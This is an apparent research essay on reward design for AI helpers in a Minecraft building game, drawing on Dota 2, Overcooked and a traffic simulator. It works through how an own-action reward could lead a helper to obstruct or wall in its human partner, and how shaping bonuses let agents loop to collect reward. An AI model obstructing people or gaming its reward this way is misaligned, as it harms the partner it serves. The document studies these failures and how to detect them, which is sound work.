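Most worryingly, the own-action reward may give the helper an incentive to stop the human from acting so that it can do the building itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn in a footnote that the reward "could be dangerous" for this reason.

A small example shows where the incentive comes from. Ten blocks remain, each player can place one per step, and the helper knows where they all go. If the two cooperate, they finish in five steps, and the shared return is

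$$2\,(1+0.95+0.95^2+0.95^3+0.95^4)\approx9.05$$

Half of this, 4.52, is the helper's part. Now suppose the helper spends the first step shutting the human out, perhaps by blocking the only door, and then places all ten blocks alone:

$$0.95+0.95^2+\dots+0.95^{10}\approx7.62$$

When the helper obstructs, the human earns nothing, so the shared return and the helper's own return are both 7.62. Cooperation raises the shared return to 9.05, but the helper's own share of that is only 4.52. A helper rewarded only for its own actions therefore earns more by obstructing, even though the house takes more than twice as long to build.

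The incentive depends on how much work is left:

| Blocks left | Shared return, cooperating | Helper's part, cooperating | Either return, obstructing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 9.05 | 4.52 | 7.62 |
| 50 | 28.90 | 14.45 | 17.54 |
| 100 | 36.92 | 18.46 | 18.89 |
| 200 | 39.76 | 19.88 | 19.00 |

With 200 blocks left, the helper has enough to do for a long time. Obstructing the human would leave it extra blocks to place at the end, but discounting makes those almost worthless, so the helper loses more by using a step on obstruction than it gains. When few blocks are left, every block the human places is one that the helper loses. The incentive to obstruct is therefore strongest when little work remains, which would normally be near the end of a house.

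Obstruction also becomes more attractive as the helper gets better at predicting the goal. The example assumes that the helper already knows where every block goes. A less well-informed helper needs to watch the human build, so shutting the human out would cut off its main source of information. Suppose it always placed blocks correctly while the human was working nearby, but was right only with probability $p$ on its own. Obstruction would then earn very roughly $(2p-1)\times7.62$, which beats 4.52 only if $p$ is above 80%. The hidden goal therefore gives some protection, but less as the helper improves, so good behaviour from a weak helper is little evidence that a stronger one will behave well.

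In Minecraft, the helper could obstruct the human by standing in a narrow passage or walling the human in, because the two players can't occupy the same location and can only reach a limited distance. By standing still, the helper loses only time. By building a wall, it loses a point for every block that isn't part of the house, and the human can break the wall. In the ten-block example, if it took two such blocks to shut the human out and the human never broke them, the helper would still come out ahead, at 5.29. With three, it would fall behind, at 4.03, unless it removed them after finishing the house, which would bring it back up to 5.49.

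Laidlaw and colleagues don't report any obstruction in their experiments. In their best run with the own-action reward, the human model and the helper together completed slightly more of the house than the human model did alone, which would be surprising if the helper regularly obstructed the human. But that helper built only about 7% of the house, and the human model left a lot unfinished, so the helper had little ability or reason to obstruct. Pairing a stronger helper with a faster human would be a better test.

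To test for obstruction, researchers can run the human model from the same saved states with and without the helper. If the helper's own return is positive but the pair earns less together than the human earns alone, the helper is gaining at the human's expense. A lower return for the human is not enough to show obstruction, because the human should earn less when a useful helper takes over some of the work. It also helps to count how often the human tries to move and can't. The helper's goal percentage isn't useful here, because a helper that shuts the human out and builds everything itself would score very well.

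### Team spirit in Dota 2

The best-known use of individual rewards in a team comes from OpenAI Five, five agents that learned the video game Dota 2 and beat its world champions in April 2019. In the game, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base, and a match lasts about 20,000 steps. All five agents trained with PPO and used copies of the same network.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a setting called "team spirit", written $\tau$, that controls how much the agents share their rewards. If hero $i$ earns an individual reward $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, then the agent receives

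$$r_i=(1-\tau)\,\rho_i+\tau\,\bar\rho$$

At $\tau=0$ each agent gets only its own reward, and at $\tau=1$ every agent gets the team's average reward. Berner and colleagues wanted to end at $\tau=1$ because the goal was for the team to win. They started lower because sharing less reward early in training reduces the variance of the updates and gives each agent a clearer signal while it is learning to fight.

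The schedule varied. An OpenAI (2018) announcement describes raising team spirit from 0 to 1 over training. For Rerun, a second training run that used the final version of the game and settings, Berner and colleagues started team spirit at 0.3 and, beginning on day 13, raised it to 0.8 over a day or two. They had planned to go on to 1.0, as they had in the original run, but Rerun reached the original system's skill before then.

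They also compared fixed values early in training. At the beginning, 0 was best, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. By the time the agents had reached medium skill, 0.5 gave the fastest progress. Berner and colleagues hypothesized that 1.0 would be best later on. The comparison therefore supports starting low and raising the value fairly soon. It doesn't establish how high the value has to go, and Rerun shows that agents can become extremely good with a value of 0.8.

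Fully individual rewards seem to have made the agents selfish, as you would expect. Gershgorn (2018), in *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team*, reported that the agents at first stole kills from each other and began to work together as OpenAI turned up team spirit. Stealing a kill is much like placing the brick that the human was about to place, because the team gets about the same result but a different player gets the reward. The news report gives no figures, and Berner and colleagues report no measurements of kill-stealing either, so it's hard to know how common it was or how much it hurt the team.

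A problem with one item suggests that individual rewards can add noise. The Divine Rapier is a powerful weapon that drops when its owner dies, and either team can then pick it up. In Rerun, where the item was available from the start, agents that began using it got steadily worse. When Berner and colleagues banned it, training went well again. The original run didn't have this problem, and they suspect this is because they introduced the item only after team spirit had reached 1. They guess that transferring such a valuable item makes rewards more variable, so the agents can't learn a reliable value function. Sharing rewards would presumably help when the item passes between teammates, because the new owner's gain would offset the old owner's loss. Berner and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

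OpenAI Five differs from a Minecraft helper in that all five agents were learning, they saw nearly the same information, and none had a hidden goal. Even at $\tau=0$ they weren't completely selfish, because every agent received the rewards for winning and for destroying buildings. A Minecraft helper trained on the own-action reward is rewarded only for the pieces it built itself, not for finishing the house.

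### A comparison in a traffic simulator

In *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao (2023) compared individual, team and difference-style rewards in the same task. They trained a group of simulated cars to make a self-driving car crash, to find its weaknesses. Each test car earned 1 if the front of the self-driving car hit it, and lost 1 if it collided with another test car. The team reward was the sum of these individual rewards.

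In one version each car learned from its own reward, and in another every car got the team's reward. The third version started from the team's reward and added a correction for how each car affected the others. The correction compared what the other cars would go on to earn if this car vanished immediately with what they would earn if it vanished one step later. The difference is what the car's presence during that one step was worth to the others. Running the simulation to the end for each comparison would take a lot of computation, so a second network was trained to estimate the results.

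Ayvaz and colleagues tested the trained cars from 10,000 random starting positions. The corrected reward did slightly better than individual rewards and clearly better than the plain team reward, which suggests that individual rewards also beat the team reward. They attribute the team reward's poor performance to the lazy agent problem, since a car that drove badly was still rewarded for crashes that other cars caused.

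They call the results very preliminary, and performance varied between training runs. The task also suits individual rewards, because whether a car gets hit depends largely on its own driving, and cars can do fairly well for the team by doing well for themselves. The correction included an agent's effect on the others and still gave the agents something they could learn from, and this part of the result carries over best to a helper. Individual rewards are therefore not the only alternative to a plain team reward. But the correction requires predicting what the partner would do without the helper, which a fixed human model makes possible.

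### How much of the human's reward to keep

Between the own-action reward and the shared reward there is a whole range of mixtures:

$$r_w=R^R+w\,R^H$$

At $w=0$ this is the own-action reward and at $w=1$ it is the shared reward. (Team spirit for two players is the same thing up to a constant factor, with $w=\tau/(2-\tau)$.)

**Full replacement** uses $w=0$ throughout, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. It is the easiest option to set up and reasonable as an experiment, because it shows how much of the problem comes from the human's rewards. If the helper still does nothing, something else must be the cause. Full replacement is harder to justify for a helper that will work with people, unless there is good reason to think the helper can hardly affect what the human is able to do.

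**A fixed mixture** keeps $w$ somewhere between 0 and 1. The noise falls faster than the weight, because the human's term in the variance is multiplied by $w^2$. At $w=0.7$ about half of that noise is already gone. In the ten-block example, cooperating earns the helper $4.52(1+w)$ and obstructing still earns it 7.62, so cooperation wins if

$$w>\frac{7.62}{4.52}-1\approx0.69$$

A half-and-half mixture would not be enough. The threshold also varies with the situation: it is about 0.02 with 100 blocks left and 0.85 with two, and it would be higher if the helper could shut the human out without losing a step. A correct block that the human would have placed $k$ steps later is worth $1-0.95^k w$ to the helper. Any $w$ below 1 therefore leaves some extra reward for taking the block, so a mixture can weaken the side effects but can't rule them out.

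**A gradual return to the shared reward** starts with $w$ at or near 0 and raises it to 1 during training. The helper first learns to build, using a clearer signal, and then learns to take the human into account. By the end it is training on the right objective, so PPO can correct habits that earned more reward only under the own-action reward. This looks like the best option in theory, and experience with Dota 2 gives it some support.

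It could still go wrong. Under the same pessimistic assumptions as in the earlier break-even calculation, placing a block pays only if

$$p>\frac{1}{2-0.95^k w}$$

For $k=10$ this rises from 50% at $w=0$ to 71% at $w=1$. A helper that is right 60% of the time would learn to build in the first phase and could then stop as $w$ increased. Stopping would then be correct, because its guesses hurt the pair more than they help. The schedule can't make up for poor predictions, so it makes sense to check the helper's accuracy before raising $w$.

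The timing of the move back to the shared reward also matters. In the Minecraft experiment, the entropy bonus had fallen to almost nothing before training was half over. If the move began only after that, the helper would have little randomness left to discover better ways of working with the human, so it would probably be better to start earlier or keep the bonus higher for longer. The value function also needs time to adjust, because the returns it predicts grow as more of the human's reward is added back.

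Berner and colleagues introduced new game features using a routine that would also be sensible for changes to team spirit. They phased in each feature gradually, watched the agents' skill rating, and if it fell, went back and tried again more slowly. They also tried choosing team spirit at random for each game and telling the agents its value, hoping the agents would explore different styles of play, but soon decided this wasn't helping and dropped it.

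Nobody seems to have tried a gradual return to the shared reward with a helper that can't see the goal. The PPO settings that Laidlaw and colleagues list include schedules for the entropy bonus and the block-placing loss, but no schedule for the reward and no mixture of own and shared rewards. The *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* package includes the code for all the paper's experiments, so it would be a good place to start. A useful comparison would train helpers with $w$ fixed at 0, 0.7 and 1, and another with $w$ rising from 0 to 1, and score them all on the shared return. It should also include a faster human model that leaves less work undone, since otherwise the helpers may have little reason to get in the way.

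Whichever option you choose, it is best to use the shared return to decide which version of the helper to keep. This adds almost no computation, because the simulator still calculates the human's rewards even when PPO doesn't receive them. PPO needs a clear signal for every update, but choosing between finished helpers requires only an average over many episodes, and 1,000 episodes are enough to remove most of the noise.

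## Adding bonuses for useful steps and penalties for idleness

The own-action reward removes part of the shared reward. Designers can also add terms to the shared reward, so that the helper earns extra for useful steps or loses points for doing nothing. These are the simplest kinds of reward shaping, and they seem an obvious choice for an inactive helper.

### A penalty for doing nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues did use an idleness penalty, but for a different agent. They trained a builder to work alone with the goal in view, using AlphaZero, an algorithm that plans by searching through possible sequences of actions. To encourage it to act and explore, they subtracted 0.2 for every no-op, the action of doing nothing. The settings they list for the PPO and AssistanceZero helpers include no such penalty. (The caption above the lone builder's settings also mentions assistant training, so it isn't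 completely certain that the helpers went without one.)

The idleness penalty does little harm to a lone builder, which can see where every block goes and so has no good reason to wait. A helper often has good reason to wait, because the human's next few actions may resolve its uncertainty.

Suppose that every action except placing or breaking a block costs the helper 0.2. A block that is correct with probability $p$ earns $2p-1$ on average, so placing one beats waiting if

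$$2p-1>-0.2,\quad\text{or}\quad p>0.4$$

Without the idleness penalty, the helper needs 50% confidence to make a placement. With the penalty, waiting loses 0.2, while a placement at 45% confidence loses 0.1 on average, so the helper goes ahead. A hundred such placements would leave the house about ten actions further from completion than if the helper had waited.

With a penalty of $c$ for idleness, placing a block beats waiting when the helper's confidence is above $(1-c)/2$. An untrained helper that is right 10% of the time would need a penalty of 0.8 before placing blocks did as well as waiting, and it would then keep placing blocks at any confidence above 10%, even later in training. With a penalty of 0.2, the expected reward for its early attempts is still 0.6 lower than for waiting, compared with 0.8 lower without the penalty. A penalty of 0.2 is therefore too weak at the start of training,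 when the helper learns to avoid building, and too strong later, when the helper knows enough to make many guesses at 40 to 50% confidence.

If only no-ops are penalized, as with the lone builder, the helper can avoid the penalty more easily by walking back and forth than by building. Its action log would then contain far fewer no-ops, but it would build no more than before.

Penalizing movement as well prevents this workaround but creates new problems. Suppose the helper is certain of one block that is ten steps away. Walking there and placing it now earns about −1.0 in total, while spending the same eleven steps on nearby guesses at 45% confidence earns about −0.9, so the helper gets more reward by staying where it is and guessing. It can also repeatedly place and break the same block. Without discounting, each two-step cycle earns 0, while waiting for two steps earns −0.4. Some of the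 baseline Minecraft helpers already behaved like this without any penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues also ended the lone builder's episode if 100 steps passed without the house getting closer to completion than ever before. This rule tracks progress rather than activity, so the builder can't keep the episode going by walking in circles. But it would do little for a helper, because the human's progress would keep the episode going.

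Some designers penalize activity instead. In a small cooking game in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), an agent loses 0.2 points for each move it makes and nothing for staying still, while both agents share 10 points for each delivery. An agent that stands still gets the same share of the reward for its partner's deliveries without losing any points. The delivery reward is large enough to make moving worthwhile in that game, but the same penalty would push a Minecraft helper further towards inaction.

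### Bonuses in Overcooked

Bonuses for intermediate steps have worked better, mostly in Overcooked, a cooking game that many researchers use to study cooperation between people and AI. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. To serve one soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook, fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to the serving area. The game's own reward comes only when they deliver the soup, so cooks acting at random hardly ever earn it.

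Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced the research version of the game and gave agents extra reward for three of the steps. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) and *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for agents that keep learning new tasks, use these amounts:

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Put an ingredient in a pot | 3 |
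| Pick up a dish | 3 |
| Pick up a finished soup | 5 |
| Deliver the soup (the task itself) | 20 |

A complete soup therefore earns 17 points in bonuses on top of the 20 for delivery. In *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests models that take in both images and text, each step earns 2 points and a delivery earns 10, and the bonuses make up half the total. They also count towards the final score, so a pair can score 10 points for a soup it never serves.

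Versions of the game differ on who gets the bonuses. In *MEAL*, both cooks get each bonus, no matter who took the step. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), each cook gets half the value of the bonuses it earns, and the two split the delivery reward equally. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) also gives each bonus only to the cook that earned it, but gives both cooks the delivery reward. The trade-off is the same as the one between the shared reward and the own-action reward, although sharing the delivery reward gives the cooks less reason to grab steps from each other.

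Carroll and colleagues reduced the bonuses to zero in a straight line over the first 1 to 7 million steps of training, depending on the kitchen and the training method. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) writes this schedule as

$$r_{\text{train}}=r_{\text{task}}+\alpha(t)\,r_{\text{bonus}},\qquad \alpha(t)=\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{t}{H}\right)$$

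where $t$ is the number of steps so far and $H$ is the step at which the bonuses run out. (The paper gives $H$ as 15 million in its text and 60 million in its list of settings.) After that, the agents train on deliveries alone.

How much the bonuses matter depends on the kitchen. Without them, ordinary PPO in *Equilibrium Selection* could not learn Forced Coordination, a layout where the cooks have to pass things to each other, within a million steps. *CooT* (2025) compares two methods that train an agent with a varied population of partners. In the Coordination Ring layout, removing the bonuses cut the average return from 41.1 to 10.2 for one method and from 40.3 to 4.6 for the other. In Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks can work fairly independently, removing them made little difference, with one method falling from 134.0 to 130.9 and the other rising from 127.4 to 133.5. Each average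 comes from only three training runs, and the runs averaging 10.2 varied widely.

### Why this may not carry over to a helper

The Overcooked bonuses did not prevent idle helpers. Carroll and colleagues trained helpers with fixed human models, as Laidlaw and colleagues later did, and included the bonuses. On most layouts, helpers that trained with a competent human model from the start never learned to play well and left the human model to collect the reward alone. Overcooked has no hidden goal, so it seems a capable partner can be enough to make a helper idle.

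Changing the helper's partner worked. The helper first played with a copy of itself, and the human model gradually replaced the copy, between 0.5 and 3 million steps into training in the Cramped Room layout. Forced Coordination didn't need this, because neither cook can earn anything there alone. In Minecraft, the copy would need to see the goal to play the human's part, but a human model that starts out very slow might have a similar effect. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report trying either approach.

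The two games also have different problems. In Overcooked the reward comes too rarely for a beginner to find it, and bonuses fill the gap. The Minecraft reward already pays for every correct block. The helper's trouble is that most of its attempts are wrong, and a larger reward for correct blocks doesn't tell it which blocks those are. It does make guessing more attractive. With an extra $b$ points for each correct block, placing one pays if

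$$p(1+b)-(1-p)>0,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{1}{2+b}$$

A bonus of half a point gives a threshold of 40%, the same threshold as an idleness penalty of 0.2 gives. The helper can't earn the bonus just by walking around, but it still learns to make guesses that, on average, damage the house.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) is a version of the cooking game that is closer to Minecraft in this respect. The recipe varies, and in some kitchens only one cook can see it. The agents get bonuses only for steps that fit the current recipe, so they aren't rewarded for making the wrong soup. But if a cook doesn't know the recipe, the same action sometimes earns a bonus and sometimes doesn't, so the bonus is noisy in much the same way as the reward for placing a block.

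### Letting a language model write the bonuses

Picking bonuses by hand takes a lot of trial and error. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, had a language model write them for Overcooked instead:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and of the data the simulator records. It writes four reward programs, each of which turns the events of a step into a separate bonus for each cook.
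2. Automatic checks reject programs that crash, give random results or lack limits on the size of the bonus. The language model gets a few chances to repair errors.
3. For each remaining program, a new pair of cooks trains from scratch for 21 rounds with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents. Each cook's reward is the delivery reward plus a fixed multiple of its bonus.
4. The system ranks the programs by delivery reward alone. It then passes the results back to the language model, along with some measures of how the cooks behaved, and the language model writes four more.

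Urgun and Gungor compared the results with training on the delivery reward and no bonuses. The figures are average delivery rewards per episode of 200 steps:

| Layout | No bonuses | Best of first four | Best of second four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

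The largest relative gain was in Coordination Ring, where the cooks went from about 0.65 soups per episode to 7.65. (The paper prints 0.15 for the starting figure, but this matches neither the reward of 13 nor its own claim of a nearly 12-fold increase.)

The comparison shows that the language model's bonuses are much better than none. It doesn't show that they are better than the usual 3, 3 and 5, which Urgun and Gungor didn't test. They also compared the best of several programs with a single baseline, which favours the programs somewhat, and their margins of error describe variation between episodes, not between training runs. Both cooks were learning and neither stood in for a person, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such bonuses would get a helper to work alongside a competent human model.

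Ranking programs by deliveries is a sensible safeguard. If a program leads the cooks to collect bonuses without serving soup, it scores badly and drops out. One of the behaviour measures could also be useful for helpers. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the total bonuses of the two cooks, it is

$$\frac{|S_1-S_2|}{|S_1|+|S_2|}$$

This figure is 0 when the cooks earn equal bonuses and 1 when one of them earns everything. If bonuses go to whoever takes the step, the figure would be 1 when a helper leaves all the work to its partner. In the Forced Coordination layout, the figure fell as the programs improved.

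### Collecting a bonus in a loop

The classic failure of bonuses is that an agent keeps earning the same one. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm gave a simulated rider a bonus for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it. The rider learned to circle the starting point, since it earned the bonus on part of each lap and lost nothing on the rest.

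A half-point bonus for correct blocks would create the same loophole in Minecraft. Placing a correct block would earn 1.5 points and breaking it would lose 1, so each cycle would gain half a point. With a discount factor of 0.95, a helper that is sure only one block is correct would earn 1.5 by placing it once and about 5.6 by placing and breaking it indefinitely. The incentive to loop disappears if breaking a correct block also takes back the bonus. Potential-based shaping formalizes this idea and provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

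The Minecraft reward might already contain such a loop. If placing the wrong type of block where another type is needed earns 0 rather than −1, and breaking it earns the usual +1, the helper could gain a point every two steps. This probably isn't why the baseline helpers kept placing and breaking the same block, because they trained on the shared reward, and the own-action reward would have made the loop easier to learn.

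Repetitive behaviour can also have causes other than bonuses. Gessler and colleagues found that trained Overcooked agents sometimes stood in corners or kept putting down and picking up the same onion when they played with people. In their experiments, most of the trouble with unfamiliar partners came from situations the agents hadn't met in training. Starting training episodes from more varied situations raised the average score with unfamiliar partners from 59 to 140 in one kitchen. The reward is encouraging a repetitive behaviour if it adds up to a positive total over one full cycle; otherwise, the behaviour has another cause.

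### Choosing what to reward, how much and for how long

Rewarding results is better than rewarding activity. For an inactive helper, this means rewarding correct blocks that it placed itself, and taking the bonus back if anyone breaks them. Bonuses for being in the right place are riskier, because a helper that earns one at every step for being close to a pot can collect it by standing there. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) includes bonuses for being close to a pot, a soup or the dish dispenser, as part of an attempt to train agents with varied habits. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* sets its distance bonuses to 0.

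The lowest confidence at which you would want the helper to act determines how large the penalty or bonus can be. If that threshold is 48%, the formulas above allow an idleness penalty of 0.04 or a bonus of about 0.08 per correct block. Terms this small will hardly offset the losses of an untrained helper, so I don't expect them to be enough on their own to get the helper to act.

Much larger bonuses, nearly equal to the delivery reward, work in Overcooked because every rewarded step is necessary for making soup and the bonuses are temporary.

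The bonuses need to end before training does, so that the helper has some time to train on the real reward alone. When Carroll and colleagues trained populations of agents together, the bonuses ran out between about 38% and 88% of the way through training, depending on the kitchen. For a helper with a hidden goal, it makes more sense to tie the schedule to accuracy and start reducing the bonus once more than half of the helper's placements are correct. If the helper stops building when the bonus ends, it probably needs better predictions, as it would if it stopped during a gradual return to the shared reward.

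## Measuring what the fixes bought

Laidlaw and colleagues changed the PPO helper one step at a time. They removed the network's memory, switched to the own-action reward, and then added the block-placing loss, which teaches the network the correct block type for each spot where it has just placed a block. They tested each version over 1,000 episodes, as they had the baseline.

| Helper | House completed | Human actions | Built by helper | Built by human |
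|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (human model alone) | 70.8% | 200 | – | 70.8% |
| PPO with memory, shared reward | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| Memory removed | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% | 70.2% |
| Own-action reward added | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Block-placing loss added | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% | 66.9% |

The last column isn't in the paper. It is the completed share minus the helper's share, which should roughly equal the share the human model built. The margins are about one percentage point for the first and third columns of figures and three actions for the second.

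Switching to the own-action reward made the house slightly more complete but saved the human model no work, while adding the block-placing loss saved it nine actions without changing how complete the house was. Of the final helper's 7.2 points, 3.3 made the house more complete than it was with the human model alone, and 3.9 replaced building that the human model would otherwise have done. At 2.8 actions per point, 3.9 points should save about 11 actions, which is close to the nine in the table, so the three measures agree.

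This is still very little help. The human model completed 70.8% of a house in 200 actions, so a whole house needs at most about 280 correct actions. The helper's net contribution of 7.2% is therefore about 20 correct actions over as many as 1,500 steps. AssistanceZero built 27% with the same human model.

### Neither fix did much alone

The appendix, which has results for 21 PPO variants, doesn't show the steady gain from each change that appears in the main table. Here are the helper's shares for the variants that kept PPO's standard terms (the entropy bonus and the value-function loss). Entries marked with an asterisk come from the main table because the appendix has no row for plain PPO.

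| Auxiliary losses | No memory, shared reward | No memory, own-action reward | Memory, shared reward | Memory, own-action reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2%* | 0.0% (3.5%*) | 0.0%* | not reported |
| Block-placing | 0.3% | **7.2%** | −0.6% | 0.0% |
| Goal-prediction | −1.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Both | −3.0% | 2.8% | −0.3% | −1.1% |

Without memory, the own-action reward alone gave the helper a share of 0.0% in the appendix, the block-placing loss alone gave 0.3%, and the two together gave 7.2%. The effect of each change depends on whether the other is present, so the order of the rows in the main table affects how much credit each fix seems to deserve. If Laidlaw and colleagues had added the block-placing loss first, it would have looked harmful, because the helper's share would have fallen from 2.2% to 0.3% before rising to 7.2% with the own-action reward.

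The same pattern appears among the helpers that also had the goal-prediction loss. Adding the block-placing loss lowered the share from −1.0% to −3.0% under the shared reward and raised it from 0.6% to 2.8% under the own-action reward. The pattern disappears for helpers with memory, and no combination of reward and losses raised their share clearly above zero.

The fixes probably interact because each leaves unsolved the problem that the other addresses. With the own-action reward alone, the helper gets a clearer signal, but mostly learns from it that its guesses are wrong. With the block-placing loss alone, its guesses about block types should improve, but PPO has to detect the benefit through the noise of the human's rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues don't test this explanation, but logging the share of correct placements for all four helpers would be an easy way to do so.

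The goal-prediction loss didn't help. Adding it to the best helper cut its share from 7.2% to 2.8%.

The remaining eight variants all had both auxiliary losses, and each left out one of PPO's standard terms:

| Helper with both auxiliary losses | Standard PPO | No entropy bonus | No value-function loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, own-action reward | 2.8% | −14.4% | 0.0% |
| No memory, shared reward | −3.0% | −2.6% | −1.6% |
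| Memory, own-action reward | −1.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Memory, shared reward | −0.3% | 0.0% | −4.2% |

The worst result came from removing the entropy bonus from the 2.8% helper. The house ended up 62.4% complete, 8.4 points less than the human model completes alone. The helper did 14.4 points of net damage, so the human model must have contributed about six points more than usual, presumably by repairing some of it. Nobody reported the same test on the 7.2% helper, so it isn't clear whether it would fail in the same way.

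Of the 21 variants, only the 7.2% and 2.8% helpers scored above zero by more than their margins of error. Both had no memory and used the own-action reward, the block-placing loss and all of PPO's standard terms. The fixes worked only in this narrow setup, and someone who tried just one of them in a similar environment could easily conclude that it was useless.

### Two results for what looks like the same helper

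The main table and the appendix give different results for what looks like the same configuration, a helper with no memory, the own-action reward and no auxiliary loss. The main table gives 3.5%, with a margin of 0.7, while the appendix gives 0.0%, with a margin of 0.0. The completed share is 74.0% in the main table and 71.6% in the appendix. These gaps are too large to be rounding, and testing a single trained helper twice would be unlikely to produce them.

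Laidlaw and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two figures may come from separate training runs, or from runs with different settings that the tables don't list. Or one of the tables could contain a mistake. The appendix figure fits slightly better with their remark that, without the block-placing loss, the helper has more trouble learning to place blocks at all.

Whichever figure is right, the effect of the block-placing loss depended on the reward. Adding the loss gained either 3.7 or 7.2 points under the own-action reward and lost 1.9 under the shared reward. But the effect of the own-action reward on its own depends on which figure is used. It was a small improvement according to the main table, while according to the appendix, a helper that had been contributing 2.2% stopped contributing.

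If the two figures do come from repeated training of the same helper, the conflict is more serious, because chance differences between training runs can then change a score by 3.5 points, half of what the best PPO helper achieved.

### Fewer human actions can mean less building

Counting only human actions is misleading for several of these helpers. With one variant, trained on the shared reward with the goal-prediction loss and no memory, the human model took 194 actions, compared with 200 alone. But the pair completed only 68.2% of the house, and the helper's own share was −1.0%. The human model still needed 2.8 actions per percentage point, the same as when it builds alone, so it took fewer actions only because it built less.

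The human model took 191 actions both with the best helper and with the one that also had the goal-prediction loss. The first pair completed 74.1% of the house and the second 71.5%, hardly more than the human model completed alone.

The completed share can also mislead. A helper with memory, the shared reward and the goal-prediction loss reached 72.9%, about two points above the human model alone, although the helper's own share was 0.1% and the human model took 203 actions. Either the human model happened to do well in those episodes or the helper affected it in a way the measures don't capture. With this many variants, a few differences of that size are likely to occur by chance.

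The helper's share alone doesn't show who benefits, because it also counts blocks the human was about to place. The final PPO helper and AssistanceZero look useful on all three measures: the house is more complete, the human does less, and the helper's share is large enough to explain the difference.

The inert helpers serve as a control. Three variants scored 0.0% with margins of 0.1 or less, so they contributed almost nothing to the house. With them, the human model completed between 70.9% and 71.6% of the house and took 200 or 201 actions, nearly the same as alone. This suggests that a second body in the world doesn't slow the human model down much. It also shows roughly how much the figures vary when the helper contributes almost nothing.

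None of the three measures records how fast the pair works, even though the discounted return rewards early progress. A house that ends 74% complete scores the same whether it reached that level after five minutes or in the last second.

### How much could be luck

Laidlaw and colleagues define their margins of error only for their study with real people, where the margins are 90% confidence intervals. Judging by their size, the margins in these tables almost certainly describe variation between test episodes with one trained helper. AssistanceZero's share has a margin of 1.5 points in the main table and 4.6 in a separate appendix test, about three times as much. Testing on a tenth as many episodes would widen a margin by a factor of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$, and the test commands in the released code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, are set to 100 episodes.

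They therefore estimate only how this particular helper would do on more houses, not how it would do if you trained it again from a different random start. Reinforcement learning results can vary considerably from one run to the next, and Laidlaw and colleagues mention no repeated runs for any PPO variant. Readers could easily mistake a margin of one point around 7.2% for a claim about the method.

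If the conflict between the tables reflects two training runs, it gives a rough idea of how much runs vary. Two results 3.5 points apart suggest a standard deviation between runs of $3.5/\sqrt2\approx2.5$ points, though an estimate from two numbers is very poor. With that much variation, you'd need about 30 runs of each helper for a difference of 1.3 points, the main table's gain from the own-action reward, to be twice its standard error. Five runs each would be enough to distinguish a helper that really builds 7% from one that builds nothing.

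Selection adds a further problem. The 7.2% helper is the best of 21 variants, and Laidlaw and colleagues seem to have picked it using the same test scores that they report for it. The best of many noisy results tends to be partly lucky. If all 21 helpers were truly worthless and their scores varied by 2.5 points from run to run, the top one would still score nearly 5% on average:

$$1.9\times2.5\approx4.7$$

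(The 1.9 is how many standard deviations above average the largest of 21 normally distributed values lies, on average.)

That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because 13 of the 21 variants scored within a point of zero, which wouldn't happen if every score varied that much. Even under that assumption, a result of 7.2% would be unusual. The best helper's advantage is therefore probably real, but repeating the same training would more likely give a result below 7.2% than above it.

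Laidlaw and colleagues chose their comparison helper, which was trained by imitation, more carefully. They screened 540 combinations of settings on 100 episodes each and retested the top 20 on 1,000. The second test removes much of the luck that comes from a short evaluation. To remove luck in training as well, you have to train the chosen helper again.

A fair check of the PPO fixes would train a helper without memory at least five times with each of the four combinations of reward and block-placing loss. It would use one set of houses to choose between the combinations and another for the final scores. Each run takes only 4.9 million steps and involves no planning, so the computation should be manageable. However, the instructions for the released code don't include a command for training a PPO helper, so anyone running the check will have to gather the settings from the paper's appendix.

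### People have not tried the PPO helpers

The study with people had sixteen participants, who each built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with the helper trained by imitation. None played with a PPO helper.

The imitation-trained helper's results give some idea of how the best PPO helper would do with real people. In simulation, with a stronger human model, the imitation-trained helper built 2.9% of the house and saved about four human actions out of 245. Participants rated its helpfulness 1.7 out of 5 on average, and some said it didn't help at all. The best PPO helper built more, 7.2%, but it worked with a weaker human model that left much more of the house unfinished. Real participants finish nearly all of a house on their own, so the PPO helper would have less to add, and its mistakes would slow them down.

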